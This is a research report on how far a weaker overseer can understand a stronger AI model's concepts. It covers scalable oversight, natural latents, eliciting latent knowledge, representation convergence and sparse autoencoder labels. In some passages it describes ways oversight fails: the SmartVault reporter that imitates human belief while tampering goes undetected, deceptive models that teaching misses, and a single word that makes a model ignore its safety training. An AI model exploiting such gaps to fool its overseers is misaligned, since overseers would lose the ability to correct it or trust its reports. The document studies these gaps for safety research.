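# How much of a stronger AI model's concepts a weaker overseer can understand

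## What it means for a weaker overseer to understand a concept

A machine learning system sorts its inputs by patterns it learns in training. Some of these patterns match ideas people already have, but others may not. This becomes a problem when a system outperforms the people who train it or approve its work, because they must judge decisions that may rest on ideas they have never had. Researchers in AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) ask how many of a stronger system's concepts a weaker judge can understand, and how to tell whether the judge has understood them.

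The usual example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move Google gave a human a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, as DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Fan Hui, a European champion advising the AlphaGo team, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone connected with the 18 AlphaGo already had on the board, according to Wired's report of the match (2016).

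So strong players came to see that move 37 was good, and one of them soon saw how it fitted that particular position. But nine years later, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) counted the general concept behind the move as not yet understood. That concept would be a pattern, stated so that a player could recognise the next position that calls for such a move.

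Move 37 is a weaker example of an alien concept than its fame suggests. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 probability to Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, so rarity alone does not show that a move rests on an alien idea. Move 37 also did not decide the game by itself. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the University at Buffalo's computer science site, cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. There may be no new concept behind the move at all, and Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo "may have had" one. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet possess. AlphaGo searched through many lines of play before each move, and a move found by search alone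 need not rest on any idea that a person could learn.

### Model, activation, concept, overseer

In this report, a model is a trained neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. For each position in the input, such as a word in a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the concept is useful for solving some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing superfluous. For example, someone can teach a person or an algorithm what a beak is, and a learner who has grasped it can use it to identify birds. Whether something counts as a concept therefore depends on whether one agent can teach it to another and whether the other then does better at a task.

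Researchers looking for concepts inside a network commonly assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is a list of numbers, and a direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For example, in a toy layer of three numbers with the direction (1, 0, 1), an input with activation (2, 0, 1) scores 3, and an input with activation (0, 2, 0) scores 0. Schut and colleagues call this linearity a strong assumption. They adopt it because simple linear methods have extracted a wide range of complex concepts from networks in several domains, and they accept that they may miss concepts that a network encodes in some other way.

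The overseer is the person or less capable model that must judge or train the stronger model. "Weaker" means worse at the task in question. A radiologist who reads scans less accurately than a model is a weaker overseer for scans, even if she is better at other tasks.

### What the model has and the overseer lacks

Schut and colleagues reuse a diagram from a 2022 paper by Been Kim, who is one of the group. In it, two overlapping circles represent what humans represent (H) and what the machine represents (M). The overlap contains the concepts they share, H − M contains those only humans have, and M − H contains those only the machine has. Schut and colleagues place move 37 in M − H.

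Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts humans and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. Their example is a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in a network and called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked the sentiment of a text. The unit correlated reasonably well with human judgments of sentiment, but Hewitt and colleagues still consider it a machine concept that partly overlaps with a human one. The familiar name makes the mismatch easy to forget.

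For oversight, M − H needs to be divided further into concepts the overseer could learn and concepts it could not. Schut and colleagues found evidence that some can be learned. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, and four top grandmasters got better at solving positions built on them. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they reasoned that AlphaZero's concepts might fall within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described as the zone between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with guidance. The same concepts might lie far outside that zone for a club player. Which concepts are learnable therefore depends on the overseer, and presumably on the quality of the teaching.

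Concepts that people could never learn are harder to identify. Hewitt and colleagues suggest adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a model to make mistakes. Changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt may make a model ignore its safety training, and nobody can yet reason about why that word has this effect and another doesn't. The researchers expect that people will never be able to reason about such cases. That forecast is hard to confirm, because a failed lesson shows only that a particular pupil didn't learn from a particular teacher, so even many failures don't rule out a better lesson that would work.

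### Five tests of understanding

"Understand" covers several abilities, and experiments in this field measure different ones. Five recur.

- Prediction: the overseer says whether the concept applies to a case it has not seen. A chess player looks at a new position and says whether a certain concept of the engine's is at work in it.
- Use: the overseer solves tasks with the concept, as a child who has learned about beaks picks out the birds in a picture book.
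- Description: the overseer puts the concept into words. A Go teacher explains that a "shoulder hit", the kind of move that move 37 was, is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the side away from the edge.
- Pointing: the overseer gets the model to apply the concept. A student asks a chess program for more puzzles on "concept 37" and receives them.
- Checking: the overseer verifies a claim that depends on the concept. A referee goes through a mathematical proof line by line and confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

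An overseer can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The referee, for example, may certify every line of a proof but have no idea why anyone would have thought of it, and be unable to use its central idea on another problem. Something similar holds for move 37. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the later Go engine KataGo analysed the game and would have made one exchange of stones first, then played the same move. That is decent evidence that the move was sound, but it doesn't explain the move, and it comes from another machine whose concepts are no easier to inspect than AlphaGo's. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raises the same difficulty about human judgments, asking who except AlphaGo could verify commentators' opinions when they disagree with its evaluation of a position.

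People can also use a concept without being able to describe it well. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that native speakers produce grammatical sentences but struggle to teach the rules they follow. Go after AlphaGo offers an example with machine concepts. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a corner invasion that AlphaGo played unusually early in the game. The textbook version gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board, and AlphaGo avoided this by leaving out several of the customary exchanges. At least one professional soon tried the idea in an official game. Another, Kim Jiseok, played a different AlphaGo novelty in a tournament and won. Baker and Fan can describe each of these sequences stone by stone. But when they try to describe the style that leads AlphaGo to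 choose them, they call it "difficult to encapsulate" and mention only flexibility and open-mindedness. Those words may well be true of AlphaGo, but they would not help a player predict its next move.

An overseer can also predict how a model will apply a concept without being able to describe the concept. Someone who has read a thousand of a model's verdicts on essays may guess the next one well but be unable to say what she is basing her guess on. Pointing to a concept requires almost nothing of the overseer. The student who asks for puzzles on concept 37 needs only the label. Hewitt and colleagues, who want people to coin words for machine concepts, say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

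### The prediction test in numbers

Kim and colleagues propose measuring understanding by prediction. Their setting is what they call agentic interpretability, a multi-turn conversation in which a language model works out what its user knows and teaches accordingly, so that the user understands the model better. They write the concept as a function *f*, which takes an input *x* and, where relevant, the model's output *y*, and returns a value *c*. For "would this model rate this answer as good?", *c* is yes or no. After the lesson, the user sees new cases and guesses the value for each, and the experimenter compares these guesses, *ĉ*, with the true values. For example, if the model has taught the user that it rates flowery language highly, she should now predict more accurately which new answers it will rate as good.

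The paper is a position paper and runs no such test, so the figures here are only an illustration. Take 100 new cases and balance them, so that the concept applies to 50 and not to the other 50. Guessing then scores 50 on average, and a perfect grasp scores 100. An overseer who scores 75 has closed half the distance:

(75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5

The test should include about as many cases where the concept applies as cases where it doesn't. If the concept applied to 90 of the 100 cases, an overseer could score 90 by answering "yes" every time, without understanding the concept. The number of cases also matters. With 100 balanced cases, nearly one in five guessers would score 55 or more, so a score of 55 is little evidence of understanding. A score of 75 is very unlikely to come from guessing, but its margin of error still runs from about 66 to 84, so the overseer may have closed anywhere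 from a third to two thirds of the distance between 50 and 100. Testing her before the lesson helps show how much the lesson taught her. If she scored 60 before it and 75 after, the lesson closed only 15 of the remaining 40 points.

Even a solid score of 75 percent doesn't show what the overseer has learned. She may know the answer in half the cases and guess on the rest, or she may be applying a human concept, such as floweriness, that happens to agree with the model's in three cases out of four. Overseers of these two kinds would score differently on plainly written answers that the model rates highly, so a careful tester would look for such cases.

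The test also needs an answer key, so someone must be able to query *f*. Where nobody can, Kim and colleagues test whether the pupil can use the concept by checking whether their Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, goes up. This is a looser measure, since ratings also rise with practice. Asking the model to explain its concept can't replace querying it because, as Kim and colleagues point out, models have little insight into why they behave as they do.

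### Supervising a model that is stronger than its supervisor

Ordinary supervised training relies on labellers who are better at the task than the model that learns from them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Ansh distinguishes two ways to respond when the labellers are no better than the model.

Scalable oversight helps the overseer judge a stronger model's answers. A human rater choosing between two answers might ask the model to criticise both before she decides, or watch two copies of the model argue against each other. The hope is that verifying an answer is generally easier than producing it. The help also has to improve as models do, because a method that works only for today's model will be of little use next year. Of the five tests, scalable oversight relies on checking. The rater doesn't have to be able to invent the answer or describe the idea behind it,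 as long as she can tell a sound criticism from an unsound one.

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong student model on a weaker overseer's labels, mistakes included, without changing the overseer. The hope is that the student learns what the overseer intended instead of copying its mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student ends up better than its supervisor. This could only work if the student already has the relevant concept, or something close to it, and the labels elicit it. The overseer may understand no more at the end than it did before, having done something closer to pointing the student to the concept.

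To study either approach, an experimenter needs to know when the overseer is wrong. This is difficult if the overseer is human and the model surpasses every human, because then nobody knows the correct answers. Researchers therefore substitute a small model for the human and a larger one for the superhuman system, and choose a task for which people do have ground truth, which the experimenter withholds for scoring. Under the usual rule, which Ansh describes, only the small model may train on some correct labels, which give it its modest competence. Kim and colleagues favour language models as stand-ins because studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat.

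Using a small model in place of a human overseer has drawbacks. When Ansh wrote, only fairly strong models could follow instructions well enough to take part in scalable oversight, so those experiments had to use a narrow gap between overseer and model. A weak-to-strong experiment by OpenAI used a wide gap, with an overseer at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, but an overseer that weak could not have followed a debate. The concepts a small model lacks may also differ from those a person lacks. It may well miss things that any adult knows and share habits with the larger model that no human has.

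An overseer who cannot understand a model's concept loses the usual grounds for approving or rejecting work that depends on it. Ansh sorts tasks into those people can do themselves, those they cannot do but can evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate. A task can fall into the last group because the case for an answer depends on a concept the overseer lacks, and she may then reject good work or approve bad work. If the commentators in Seoul had held a veto over AlphaGo's moves, they might well have rejected move 37 as a blunder. An overseer who has learned from such episodes to defer to the model will also approve its real blunders and any deliberate deception. Kim and colleagues concede that teaching by conversation depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. The players in Seoul could wait a hundred moves to see how a move turned out,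 but someone who must approve a drug trial or a change to a power grid's software often has to decide before there is any result to look at.

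## When one learner's concepts can be translated into another's

An overseer in that position would be safer if every capable learner, whatever it was made of, arrived at roughly the concepts people already have. She could then question a model about the drug trial in her own terms and trust that it used them as she does. Some researchers have tried to prove when learners should arrive at the same concepts, and others have measured how closely the concepts of today's models match.

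### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that learners share concepts because of how the physical world is built. His post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the idea that only a small summary of most systems' state matters far away from them. A pedestrian crossing a road needs to know a car's position and speed, but almost nothing about the atoms in its engine. Wentworth holds that such summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that many different kinds of learner will end up using roughly the same ones. In a set of slides, Wentworth adds that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

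Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite two pieces of everyday evidence for the hypothesis. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of picking out candidate meanings before they hear it. People can also interpret many structures in neural networks.

A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that an abstraction can be useful without being unique. Competing scientific schools suggest that more than one set of concepts can work for the same phenomenon. This matters to an overseer because a model's concepts of engines and diseases could work well and still differ from hers. The reader was still hopeful, expecting that a model could learn enough useful abstractions to include the human ones.

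### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about one class of concepts. The theorem is narrower than the hypothesis, and either can fail without the other. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research programme, likewise distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions.

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they could observe there. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, which represents a concept. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. The guarantee should hold for any latent Bob might use that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

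Alice has the guarantee exactly when her latent meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent's value, X₁ holds no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ by itself is enough to work out the latent's value, and so is X₂ by itself.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. It meets the redundancy condition because two well-separated portions of the gas give the same temperature. It meets the mediation condition because someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one portion by studying those in the other.

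In the exact case, a short proof shows that natural latents translate, meaning that Bob's latent B determines Alice's latent A. By redundancy, Alice can compute A from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. Because B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once B is fixed, so the two results are independent as well. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A.

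Only natural latents carry the guarantee because Bob is free to choose his latent. He can use X₁ itself, since X₁ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with error terms. They measure these in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the flip of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows B. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about A that could remain for someone who knows only X₁ or only X₂. Then

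uncertainty about A, given B ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Someone who knows B and then looks at X₁ would have at most ε_red of uncertainty left about A. X₁ also can't add much to what B already told her about A. Anything it adds beyond B is either information it shares with X₂, which is at most ε_med, or information about A that X₂ lacks, which is at most another ε_red.

For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times, and Alice sees only the first 500 flips while Bob sees only the last 500. Given the bias, the two halves are independent, so the bias mediates between them exactly. Each half also gives an estimate of the bias to within about 0.02 (for a nearly fair coin, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022). Alice's and Bob's estimates will typically differ by about 0.03, so they will roughly agree about the coin.

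Wentworth and Lorell work out a related case in bits. Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails. If every bias is equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the result of a batch. Seeing one batch reduces the uncertainty about the other's result to 0.058 bits, which comes mainly from coins so close to fair that luck decides the majority. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about Carol's result.

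The parity of all 1,000 flips is whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Alice may count 251 heads in her half, but changing one flip in the other half would reverse the answer. With a fair coin, she has an even chance of guessing the parity, so her uncertainty is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no quantity. Knowing the coin's bias doesn't help unless it almost always lands the same way. Nothing leads both Alice and Bob to use parity, and if one of them did, the other might have no concepts from which to compute it.

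But parity is easy to teach. Anyone who can count can learn it from one sentence and, given the full record, apply it without error and so pass the prediction test. The theorem identifies concepts that a second learner can already reconstruct from its own. An overseer may still be able to understand a concept that fails the theorem's conditions if somebody teaches it to her.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice. An overseer's concepts might determine one of a model's concepts, yet working it out could take too long, just as a large number determines its prime factors but finding them may take too long. Wentworth and Lorell add that the learners would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

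### When the stronger model predicts better

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. This premise fits oversight badly, since a stronger model is often stronger because it predicts better.

Suppose the second 500 flips repeat the first 500 in the same order, and only the model has detected this. After the first half, an overseer who thinks the coin is fair gives heads an even chance on every new flip, while the model predicts each one correctly. Her concept, the bias, no longer mediates between the two halves, because they still share 500 bits given only that the coin is fair. So ε_med is 500 and the bound is useless. To explain the data, the model needs a latent that records the whole sequence of 500 flips, and nobody could work out that sequence from the bias.

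Translation in the other direction still works. The inequality requires only one set of probabilities, so it can use the model's. The model's latent mediates between the two halves of the batch, and either half reveals whether the coin came up mostly heads, so it determines the overseer's concept of a mostly-heads batch. A stronger model can therefore contain the answer to a question the overseer asks in her own terms, even if its computation involves a pattern she has never noticed.

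Wentworth and Lorell also require the premise to hold only for the observations in question, so Alice and Bob can disagree about others. A person and a model that predict the behaviour of kettles equally well could share the concept of temperature, even if their predictions about protein folding are very different.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if the model contains the answer, the overseer has to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose forecast video people would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the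 video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

To forecast the video correctly after tampering, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" This question uses only concepts that the overseer and the predictor share, so if the answer is no, the overseer can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

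The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

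| Case | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Still there | Still there |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind an undetectably hacked camera | No | Gone | Still there |

Training improves a reporter by correcting its errors on the training data, but neither reporter makes errors on that data. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

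Better labels don't remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would make errors on the new labels, but one that imitated an extremely thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would make none. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

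The overseers could also learn more physics, perhaps with AI assistants to do the research and explain it, but the reporter could then simulate a person who had learned the same physics. The overseers may also be unable to catch up with the predictor, because training a network can be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take much more training. In each version, the labels record what somebody believed, and a reporter can always fit them by predicting that person's beliefs, however well informed the person is.

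Since data alone can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter for how it works. A human simulator must contain a person's whole model of vaults and robbers, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor's model of the world gets larger and less like the person's, while the simulator's size depends only on the person. With a strong enough predictor, the simulator could become the simpler of the two.

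The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposal that uses pairs of cases with identical videos. In one case the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so a trainer could reward reporters whose answers differ between the two. A reporter might still earn this reward by basing its answers on some other hidden difference between the cases.

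These arguments are deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they consider it an open question which reporter ordinary training would produce. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites two later experiments that bear on part of this. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct, and Burns and colleagues found directions in activation space related to truth without using truth labels. Both results support the assumption that models have knowledge their answers don't reliably express. They are weaker evidence that anyone could tell a translator from a simulator in the hard cases, because experimenters can score only the questions whose answers they know.

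### Do capable models converge?

The length of the dictionary depends on how differently models and people represent the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the differences between models shrink as models improve, even when the models train on different kinds of data for different purposes. They propose that the models are all moving towards one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Here, the shadows are data such as photographs and captions, which all come from the same world.

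Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so a model trained on more tasks has fewer to choose from. Larger networks can express more representations, so they are more likely to find the best one, if one exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and if this tendency gets stronger with size, large networks should avoid needlessly complicated representations of their own.

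Huh and colleagues measured convergence between language and vision by giving captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they listed the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are on the second list, averaged over the whole collection. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more similar to one another.

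However, the language-vision scores reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, so the two models' lists shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for a collection of 1,024 pairs, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real disagreement.

Machines could also converge on concepts that people lack, so agreement between them doesn't show that an overseer shares their concepts. Huh and colleagues have some evidence that models and people do agree. The distances between colours that a language model learns from text alone closely resemble the distances people perceive. They also cite studies in which networks' representations align substantially with those in the brain. Colour is a favourable case, though, because people see it every day and have written about it at length.

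*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even if their representations are unrelated. A wider network uses longer lists of numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance. A deeper network has more layers, which also raises the score because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data typically produced. On measures that compare whole representations, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

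*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. A collection of 1,024 items may contain hardly any pictures similar to a given picture of a car, so both models pick the same ones for lack of alternatives. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, but agreement on the nearest 1 percent of each collection stayed steady. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept their agreement as the collection grew. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raise the score, but in the 2026 study neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced fine-grained agreement.

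This is roughly what we would expect from natural latents. A learner can tell that the subject is a car from either the picture or the caption, so the category is redundant between them. If the caption doesn't mention the car's pose, the learner can get it only from the picture.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best match over all layers for chance can itself remove a trend, so they regard convergence of whole representations as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) says that the competing measures differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast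 between them hard to interpret.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives more support to the sceptics. It compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and finds that they resemble one another in how they process a problem but not in how they reason from it. The resemblance was strongest on hard problems, where the reasoning failed. Networks with random parameters scored higher for similarity than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612, so shared architecture may account for much of the resemblance. Gröger and colleagues found that this similarity measure rises with network width, so comparing the two scores is more informative than looking at either alone.

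None of these scores measures human understanding. At best, they suggest that an overseer would pass the prediction test for broad categories, for example by correctly guessing that a model treats two pictures of cars as alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and that a better version of the hypothesis would consider how a system uses its representations in tasks. That use matters to an overseer too, because a shared category is of little help to her if she can't follow how the model reasons from it.

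### Whether scale widens the gap

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects very little overlap between an AI's concepts and people's. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons why advanced AI would be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he claims that an AI does not think as people do and is alien on a staggering scale. He doesn't expect checking an AI's outputs to make up for this, because he claims that no output a person could check would be powerful enough to save the world.

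Some of the strongest reasons to doubt that people could understand a stronger model's concepts come from researchers who are more hopeful. Christiano and colleagues recognise some of the structures inside large language models, but there is a good deal they don't recognise. They think it possible that models will become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability. They worry most that people won't even recognise a model's internal patterns as abstractions. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often design systems to imitate people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also accept that a system built for one narrow purpose may do best with shortcuts detached from reality. If the current overlap between human and model concepts comes from human data and design choices, it may not appear in systems that learn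 in other ways.

If Yudkowsky's claim covers every concept, it is hard to reconcile with the coarse agreement that even Koepke and colleagues find. A network that groups pictures of cars together shares at least that grouping with people. But Yudkowsky is concerned with much more capable systems, and results from captioned pictures are weak evidence about those.

Hewitt and colleagues make the more limited claim that superhuman machines will probably widen the communication gap between people and machines. They argue against what they call automatic convergence, the expectation that further scaling will close the gap. Its supporters point to how quickly the overlap between human and machine concepts has grown, as models have gone from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry, code and email drafts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could appear to narrow while machines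 were catching up with people. A machine that surpasses people can do things that nobody yet knows how to do, and people will then have to expand what they know, partly through new words.

Defenders of convergence can reply that superhuman results don't have to come from new concepts, as Schut and colleagues allow. The pressures Huh and colleagues describe should also leave stronger systems with fewer ways to represent the world, so a superhuman model might be easier to anticipate than a mediocre one.

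This reply is weaker when one of the learners is human, because more tasks, more data and larger networks push models towards a common representation but don't enlarge the overseer's brain. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that alignment between two such learners is capped by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each. All strong models could therefore converge on one representation that is still some distance from a weaker overseer's.

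Both sides could also be right about different quantities. Suppose a model has 100 concepts, of which people share 80, and its successor has 400, of which they share 120. The overlap has grown by half, as supporters of automatic convergence predict, but the number of machine-only concepts has grown from 20 to 280. Nobody has reliable counts like these, though researchers who label the internal features of networks have tried to build something like an inventory. An overseer who only wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault gains from the larger overlap, but one who has to follow the plan that kept it there may face 280 unfamiliar concepts instead of 20.

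## Labelling a model's internal features, and what scale does to the labels

Counting a model's concepts is difficult because a single number in an activation often goes up for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents each concept as its own direction and has more of these directions than its activations have numbers. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can recover the concepts by finding the few directions that add up to each activation. They try to do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network they train on the model's activations.

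### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard recipe. An encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each of the SAE's features, z₁ to zₘ. Most of the strengths are zero and none is negative. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, d, by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

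x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and b is a fixed list of numbers that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when many features are active at once, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

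For example, suppose an activation is (5, 5) and b is zero. The SAE uses one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 and another with direction (1, 0) at strength 2. They add up to (5, 4), so the squared error is 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.7, for a total of 1.7. Real SAEs are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

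Nothing in the formula refers to human concepts, so somebody still has to work out what each feature responds to.

### How a feature gets a label and a score

Researchers use language models to label features because 73,728 are too many to read through by hand. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each SAE and collected up to 15 passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-4o-mini used these passages to write a short label for the feature, such as "sentiment terms" or "math expressions". A second copy of the model was then given only the label and 100 other passages, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that didn't. It classified each passage as activating the feature or not, and the label's score was the share it classified correctly.

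In this test, a language model made predictions from the labels in place of a human overseer. With the labels for an ordinary SAE, it scored 0.90 on average, which is 80 percent of the way from guessing (0.50) to a perfect score. A person could probably use the labels about as well, since each is a short English phrase.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three other ways to score a label. In simulation, a model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to each word. In detection, it picks out the passages that contain a word that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activated the feature.

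A vague label can score well when half the test passages are random. If a feature responds to algebra but is labelled "mathematics", the label will sort nearly every passage correctly, because few random passages contain mathematics. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found signs of this problem. A language model asked to write new text that would activate a feature was less successful when given the automatic label along with the examples, apparently because some labels were too general.

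### What the labels leave out

Some features have no good label. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They excluded features that rarely fired or that stopped firing when they shortened the passages. That left 2,061, of which 1,347 (65 percent) had labels scoring at least 0.9. A person could probably understand more of the 2,061 than that, because some with low scores looked clear on inspection. The study didn't test the other 7,939. Many of those may have good labels too, but an overseer looking for unfamiliar concepts would be especially interested in features that are rare or depend on long context.

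A label may also be right about a feature's strongest activations and wrong about the rest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with people, using single units of image-recognition networks and no labels. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80 percent of the time when the new images were the two most extreme. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the new images were less extreme, coming from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. Part of the drop may be specific to single units, which often respond to several things.

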